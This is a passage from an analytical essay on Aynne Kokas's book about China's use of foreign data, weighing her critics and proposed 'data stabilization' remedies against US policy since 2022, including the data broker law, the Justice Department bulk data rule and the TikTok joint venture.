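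Paul Triolo argues in the roundtable that the book does not show that the Chinese state obtains or uses foreign users' data, because it does not specify which agencies combine the data, which companies supply it or what the government does with the result. Triolo accepts that Chinese authorities increasingly demand data from companies, but says they mainly want it for economic purposes such as monitoring power and water supplies. He calls it "fanciful" that intelligence agencies would use TikTok videos to build profiles of potential recruits. He also denies that China is building any collection of data likely to give it a strategic advantage. He thinks companies such as Google and ByteDance, TikTok's original parent, hold more data than any Chinese government body and can use it better.

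Schaefer's criticism of the book's account of social credit supports Triolo. The book says social credit profiles citizens using data from dating and payment apps. Schaefer replies that it combines only records government agencies already hold, such as tax payments and penalties for breaking the law. So the best-known supposed example of the Chinese state merging data from private apps is a misunderstanding.

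Triolo is persuasive about the missing details, but he gives little evidence for his own account of what officials want. He concedes that no outsider knows how widely the Communist Party uses companies' data in its investigations. His case against the corpus also does not refute mosaic theory, because an intelligence service interested in one naval base would need only a few records on a few hundred people, which it could assemble without a national database.

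China's data exchanges, state-led markets where organizations can buy and sell data, offer a better test of the corpus. More than 20 now operate. Cory testified in April 2026 that China's data industry reached 5.86 trillion yuan (about $816 billion) in 2024, by the government's own figures. Very little of this passes through the exchanges. The oldest, which opened in Guiyang in 2015, traded less than 5 million yuan a year before the authorities restructured it. By mid-2023, the exchanges in Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan in trades.

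Cory attributes the weak trading to a conflict in China's policy. The security rules that keep data under state control also make it risky to sell. Ownership is also unclear, because Chinese law has no settled concept of property in data. In December 2024 a district of Chongqing suspended its first auctions of digital assets, and lawyers who analyzed the failure blamed unclear rules on ownership, privacy and the transfer of public data.

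These results count against the claim in the book's subtitle that China is "winning", at least if winning means turning data into wealth through a national market. They are much weaker evidence about espionage, which would not go through an exchange. Companies can also learn from their own users without trading data. The state has had more success with data it pays to create. By December 2025 it had announced more than 40 centers where robots generate training data, and about two dozen were already running. These centers pool data produced in China, so they do not show that China exploits data from abroad.

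### Companies' motives and the state's

Ye objects that Kokas treats Chinese companies as if they were always at the mercy of the party, and so conflates their commercial interests with the state's strategy. The book's own chapter on finance suggests otherwise, since it describes private companies finding some freedom to act in a state-controlled sector. Large technology companies have evaded, influenced and profited from government policies. The government is not a single actor either. Cory cites a 2025 study that found some city-level branches of the Cyberspace Administration of China put surveillance first, while others prioritize the local digital economy.

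The cases above are consistent with this account. Kunlun could have bought Grindr because dating apps make money, and TikTok has an ordinary business reason to let engineers in China work on its product. The state could still ask for the data later, but these commercial motives make a purchase or a remote login weak evidence of a government plan.

Public evidence cannot settle whether China collects data overseas deliberately or as a by-product of business. Cory thinks this matters less than it seems, because companies' duty to cooperate applies either way. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum doubts that the National Intelligence Law was meant to make companies actively help gather information. Cory accepts that Daum may be right, but replies that China has no independent court that could hold intelligence agencies to that narrower reading.

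This is a good argument about exposure. For someone deciding whether to put medical records on a server in China, the state's ability to get them matters more than its original intentions. Intent still matters to Kokas's larger claim that China is fighting a battle for digital sovereignty, and it affects which remedies would work. A government that deliberately sought Americans' data could get around a ban on one app by buying the same data from a broker. If access is only a by-product of business, restricting the business would remove most of it.

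Zeng wants a different kind of evidence, namely examples of the harm that a rival government could do with American consumers' data. She also wants an explanation of why this is worse than what the US government could do with foreigners' data. Cory responds to the comparison by saying that American companies face courts, legislators and a critical press, and that the big American cloud companies publish reports on government requests for data. None of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia publishes such reports. Their absence explains why evidence of state access is so scarce, but it does not provide the examples of harm that Zeng wants.

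### What precaution can justify

Kokas accepts in her reply that the full risks "have not yet been realized", but argues that her critics' own points favor precaution. Triolo calls China's security laws vague, and Schaefer says the lack of evidence makes it hard for policymakers to form a sober view. Kokas responds that a risk-based approach requires regulators to estimate the risk, which vague laws make nearly impossible. She compares the problem to climate policy, where European governments acted before the worst harm occurred.

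Kokas's reply answers the demand for proof well. If companies do not report requests and no independent court reviews them, outsiders would see few documented cases whether state access was rare or routine. But for the same reason, secrecy does not show that access is common. The case for precaution then depends on how serious the harm would be and how burdensome the protection is. Kokas describes a range of precautionary policies, from not ignoring a possible risk to regulating until it is clear that no serious danger exists. Applied to China, the strictest of these could justify banning almost any connected product, because nobody can prove that the state will never ask for the data.

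General privacy rules pass this test most easily. Limits on what apps may collect or brokers may sell protect people from criminals, advertisers and every foreign government, so they would be worth having even if Beijing never requested any data. The vagueness of Chinese law is a further reason for them.

A company that can do without a market has little reason to obey its general privacy law, as DeepSeek showed in Europe. Italy banned DeepSeek's chatbot within 72 hours, and authorities in 13 European jurisdictions investigated, yet downloads rose 960% during the period of heaviest regulatory pressure, according to Christakis. Apple and Google declined a Berlin regulator's request to remove the app from their stores. In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek suspended its service, changed its practices and returned within ten weeks. If a company won't comply, a government may have to restrict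 the service itself.

Kokas's argument therefore also supports some measures aimed at China, but only for sensitive data that Chinese law can plausibly reach. A rule against giving staff in China access to Americans' health records would meet both conditions. A ban on running DeepSeek's model on an American server would not, because no data goes to China. A general rule can also take account of where data is sent, as European law does. The test that TikTok failed applies to transfers to any country without EU approval, and the EU's top court developed it in a case about transfers to the United States.

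The Irish case also shows how hard it is to act on a risk that nobody can measure. The risk was enough to put TikTok in breach of the law, but in November 2025 the High Court let TikTok continue its transfers during the appeal. The judge found the evidence of TikTok's losses "robust" and the possible harm to users' rights "far from certain", according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The Supreme Court agreed the following April, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

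## Kokas's remedies and American policy since 2022

Kokas closes her book by proposing data stabilization, which aims to make the movement of data across borders more "predictable and manageable", a phrase quoted by the Library of Congress. She takes the model from climate policy. In 2004 the Princeton scientists Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow divided the work of holding carbon emissions level for fifty years into seven "stabilization wedges". Each wedge was a measure based on existing technology, such as more efficient cars, that would start small and eventually prevent a billion tons of carbon emissions a year. Kokas's wedges are also partial measures, which governments and companies can start before anyone agrees on a sweeping law.

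The comparison with climate change explains well why action is delayed. In both fields the benefits come now and the harms later, and opponents of action call for more research or warn of economic damage. The comparison is less useful for choosing measures. Pacala and Socolow could add up their wedges because a ton of carbon is the same whatever emits it. A thousand HIV records matter more than a million game scores, so data has no such unit, and nobody can calculate how many data wedges would be enough.

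### The wedges and the case against localization

Some of the wedges are financial. Companies would report how they store and share data, and investment indices would factor in those reports, making careless companies less attractive to investors. The legal and technical wedges are industry standards, property rights in data, anti-corruption laws, and trade agreements that commit governments to common rules. The last wedge is public education. Kokas thinks most people cannot meaningfully consent to the present system because they do not understand it, and she hopes that teaching them will build support for reform.

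Kokas prefers these remedies to data localization. Zeng places stabilization between unregulated capitalism and data nationalism, and quotes Kokas's description of it as "openness with guardrails". *Beyond the Ban* (Cristiano and Monsees, 2025) reports that critics of localization call it costly and technically complex, and warn that it could split the internet into national silos. Localization can also fail to prevent access from abroad. TikTok stored Europeans' data outside China, but staff in China could still open it.

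### What she asked Congress to do

In July 2023 Kokas gave the Congressional-Executive Commission on China a more specific list. Her main recommendations were to:

- align American rules with the standards that the European Union and Japan apply to cross-border transfers, and join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact with rules on data;
- create a national privacy framework that would keep consumer data from leaving for "non-allied countries", and give states guidance and grants for data security;
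- regulate data brokers;
- make publicly traded companies tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) how, when and where they share data, and look for ways to extend reporting to private companies;
- fund the study of China, because many companies have no staff who understand what they are agreeing to there.

She also supported the RESTRICT Act, a bill on technology from foreign adversaries, as a first step toward precaution. It did not pass in that Congress.

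The recommendation on non-allied countries goes further than the book's "openness with guardrails". It restricts data by destination, though it is not localization, because data could still go to Germany or Japan. The testimony also relies less on consumers than the book does. Kokas told the commission that students in her class on TikTok read the app's terms of service, get depressed and keep using it. She concluded that the country needs regulation so that 18-year-olds do not have to make these decisions alone.

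### Objections to stabilization

Charles Dunst, in his review for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the approach realistic because it is modest, but he doubts that it will be adopted. He finds it hard to believe that companies will improve their governance or reporting unless the government pushes them, and he considers the trade proposal even less realistic, given the hostility to trade in American politics. His first objection applies more to the book's voluntary wedges than to the 2023 list, since SEC reporting and broker rules would be compulsory. But those measures need Congress or a regulator to act, and Dunst had already pointed out that a bipartisan privacy bill could not reach a vote.

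Ye doubts that shared governance would work even if governments tried it. Stabilization gives companies, officials and international bodies a joint role in setting the rules, and Ye argues that corporate power and political agendas could compromise such an arrangement. In technical standards, for example, the companies with the most engineers to send to a standards body are often the ones that collect the most data. Ye also asks what countries in the Global South could do, since they lack the technical capacity and money of the United States. The wedges do little to solve this problem. An investment index or a disclosure rule can influence companies in New York because they need American capital, but a small economy has no comparable leverage.

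Zeng worries that stabilization requires states to cooperate, while the book presents the United States and China as rivals. She notes that climate policy, which Kokas uses as a comparison, depends on both countries. Kokas's 2023 list leaves out China and concentrates on allies. An agreement among allies is easier to negotiate, but China would be free to ignore it.

### Still no general privacy law

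Since 2022, Washington has mainly regulated where Americans' data goes and has hardly regulated what companies may collect. The United States had no general federal privacy law when the book appeared and still had none in September 2026, when Congress had 49 privacy bills before it, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by December.

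The leading proposal in the House was the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would create the first nationwide framework for consumer privacy. Twenty-two states had their own privacy laws by the time of a hearing on June 3, 2026, and the bill's supporters said companies needed a single standard. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, who said "We're competing with China to innovate", not with Europe to regulate. Kokas heard the same argument from officials and companies while researching the book.

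A national standard would fit Kokas's call to harmonize state laws, but this bill would also prevent states from passing stronger rules. Hawaiʻi's consumer protection office opposed it because the state could no longer strengthen its rules as technology changed, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). Supporters promoted the bill as an alternative to European regulation, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), whereas Kokas wants American rules to move closer to Europe's. Later that month, House leaders agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill, Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports.

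### The data broker law

Congress restricted data brokers through the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect on June 24, 2024. The law bars them from selling or otherwise giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any entity those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, and its letter (FTC 2026) lists the data covered, including health, financial and genetic data, precise location, private messages, information about anyone under 17, and military status. The law sets no minimum volume, so it applies even to one person's record. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

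The law defines a broker narrowly, as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. TikTok collects most of its data from its own users, so the law would not cover a sale of that data, although Timothy Edgar, a cybersecurity expert who teaches at Harvard Law School, told Harvard Law Today that the law stops TikTok from selling data to adversary countries. Edgar is more persuasive about resale. He says a German company could buy Americans' data and sell it to a company in Dubai, which could sell it to China, and the original seller might never know.

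In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026). In the letters, the FTC said the companies had offered products involving people's military status. Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law* argues that the law is too badly drafted to enforce responsibly. One of its complaints is that a broker could violate the law by honest mistake, because a violation does not require knowing who controls the buyer.

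The trade continued after the law took effect. According to *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026), 33 brokers told California that in 2025 they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or companies tied to the same four countries. Some of these brokers may not have broken the law, because their data may not have been sensitive. Licata also describes a 2023 experiment in which Duke University researchers posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. In April 2026 US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf.

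Zeng asked Kokas to document this kind of harm. But the data came from the commercial market and the fighting was with Iran, so this is better evidence for Kokas's case against American brokers than for her claims about China.

### The bulk data rule

In Executive Order 14117 of February 2024, President Biden told the Justice Department to regulate a wider set of transactions. The resulting rule, which the department calls its Data Security Program, took effect on April 8, 2025, and full enforcement began on July 8. It covers access to data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies closely tied to them. The law firm Proskauer points out that the rule still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted.

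The rule applies when the data in a company's dealings with the same foreign party exceeds any of these thresholds within 12 months:

| Type of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

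Some government-related data, such as the location of sensitive sites, has no threshold.

The rule prohibits selling bulk data to a covered buyer and nearly all deals that give such a buyer access to bulk genomic data. It allows other vendor, employment and investment agreements only if the company meets federal security requirements. For example, an American fitness company that holds location data from 5,000 phones cannot sell the data to an advertising firm in Beijing. It can hire an engineer in Shanghai to work with the data, but only with the required safeguards. The rule does not stop the company from collecting the data or selling it to an advertiser in Ohio.

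This rule is the closest match to Kokas's proposal for keeping data away from non-allied countries. It applies to companies that sell data they collected themselves, which the broker law does not. It also partly addresses Edgar's resale problem, because an American company selling bulk data to any other foreign buyer must forbid, by contract, resale to the six countries. But the rule does not cover all the data that worries Kokas. It omits crop yields, for example, so it does little about Syngenta's farm software.

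Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but enforcement has been weak. Licata, who helped run the program at the Justice Department, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published guidance in April 2025. The department had not yet brought a civil case. It had estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. Because the rule rests on an executive order, a president can withdraw it without Congress. In a proposed class action, private plaintiffs accuse Google of breaking the rule by sharing users' sensitive information with the Chinese shopping company Temu, according to Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*.

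Licata and Edgar disagree about whether rules aimed at adversaries can work on their own. Licata argues that privacy law cannot solve the problem, because it is built around individual choice and the danger lies in large combined data sets. Edgar thinks the United States will never keep data from foreign adversaries while it leaves the rest of the market unregulated. Licata is right about laws that merely let people opt out, since most people will not. But a privacy law can also limit what companies collect, which keeps the uncollected data from reaching Beijing through a broker. Kokas proposes both general privacy rules and rules aimed at adversaries, but so far Washington has adopted only the latter.

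### TikTok from the first order to the joint venture

Washington spent far more effort on TikTok. On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed an order to cut the app off from American business unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had been reviewing ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok, since November 2019. Bu (2026) explains in *Arbitrage of the TikTok ban* that ByteDance had not notified the committee of that purchase. Beijing halted the talks on a sale because it regarded the export of algorithms as a potential security threat. American courts blocked the ban, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

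TikTok tried to satisfy officials with Project Texas, under which the American company Oracle would store US users' data and check the algorithm that chooses their videos. Congress still passed a law in April 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance divested. The law treats an app as controlled by an adversary if owners based in an adversary country hold at least 20%. It also bars TikTok from any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance after divestment, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data.

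The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. It treated the law as content-neutral and accepted Congress's concern about TikTok's data collection as sufficient justification. TikTok shut down briefly. Trump then took office, declined to enforce the law for 75 days, and extended the delay several times. Edgar says the law allowed a delay only if a sale was already under way.

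ByteDance completed a deal on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each own 15% of the new TikTok USDS Joint Venture. DeBois reports in *TikTok Deal Finally Closes a Chapter* that ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit, and that affiliates of its existing investors hold another 30.1%. Most of the board is American.

The joint venture handles data security and content moderation, and Oracle stores Americans' data. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that TikTok's existing US companies keep the advertising, marketing and e-commerce business. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, according to Schifrin, Vela and Kopelev of PBS, but the joint venture will "retrain, test and update" it. Trivium China found the algorithm's ownership less clear. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big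 winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier.

### Whether the deal solves the problem

The administration certified that the new ownership complies with the law and will "appropriately protect Americans' data and our national security". Experts who anonymously defended the deal to PBS said it adds several layers of oversight and applies the government's strictest cybersecurity standards, which no other social media company has to meet.

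In *Can the new TikTok deal really protect American democracy?*, Kokas accepts that ByteDance's share meets the investment threshold, but she objects that the deal does not address the Chinese government's control over Chinese companies abroad. She argues that if ByteDance must answer to Beijing wherever it operates, a partial restructuring may not insulate TikTok. She adds that the deal weakens congressional oversight because the executive branch negotiated around a central purpose of the law.

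Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this criticism more harshly, calling the deal "unilateral surrender" because Beijing keeps influence over what the algorithm promotes or suppresses. He also points to press investigations which found that ByteDance had asked for American users' data outside normal channels while Oracle was already working with TikTok. This second point bears more directly on whether the deal achieves the law's purpose, because the Supreme Court upheld the law on the basis of data collection. Oracle's custody of the data is a safeguard only if the joint venture can refuse such requests and has a reason to do so. As a 19.9% shareholder, ByteDance has less power to insist than it had as the parent company, but it still matters to the venture if it supplies the algorithm.

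Edgar accepts that the sale has reduced the risk of legal pressure on ByteDance, but thinks it has made other risks worse. TikTok had adopted its safeguards because American officials were watching it as a Chinese-owned company, and he sees little reason for it to keep them now. This conflicts with what the deal's defenders told PBS about the deal's cybersecurity standards. Which view is right depends on how strictly the government enforces those standards, and its record with the bulk data rule isn't encouraging.

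The deal does not reduce the amount of data TikTok collects. The new terms of service cover "new types of location information", according to AFP's *TikTok in the US goes American, but questions remain* (2026). Brookings' *TikTok may not be Chinese-owned anymore* (2025) warned before the deal closed that, without a national privacy law, American owners could also exploit detailed records of users' behavior. The deal therefore falls well short of data stabilization. It changes who profits from the data of about 200 million Americans and makes that data harder to access from China, but it sets no rules for future apps.

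### Allies and other countries' data rules

The international part of Kokas's program has made less progress. The United States has not joined the CPTPP. In July 2023, the day before she testified, the European Commission approved data transfers to American companies that accept the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. This brings some companies closer to European standards, as Kokas wanted, but the framework protects people in Europe and gives Americans no new rights at home. Two weeks after the hearing, the SEC adopted a rule that requires public companies to disclose serious cyberattacks, but not where they store their data.

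Washington has since become openly hostile to some foreign data rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign treatment of American technology companies, including limits on cross-border data flows. That July, Indonesia agreed in a trade framework to recognize that the United States adequately protects personal data, although Congress had passed no general privacy law. The agreement is a discouraging answer to Ye's question about the Global South, because Indonesia made the concession under the threat of tariffs.

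Cristiano and Monsees find that the United States treats digital sovereignty mainly as a matter of national security and technological supremacy, while the EU combines it with privacy and consumer protection. The bulk data rule and the memorandum fit that description. The United States restricts the flow of its citizens' data to six countries but presses other governments to let their citizens' data flow to American companies. Kokas's plan needs allies to agree on common standards, which they have less reason to do if Washington treats their rules as trade barriers.
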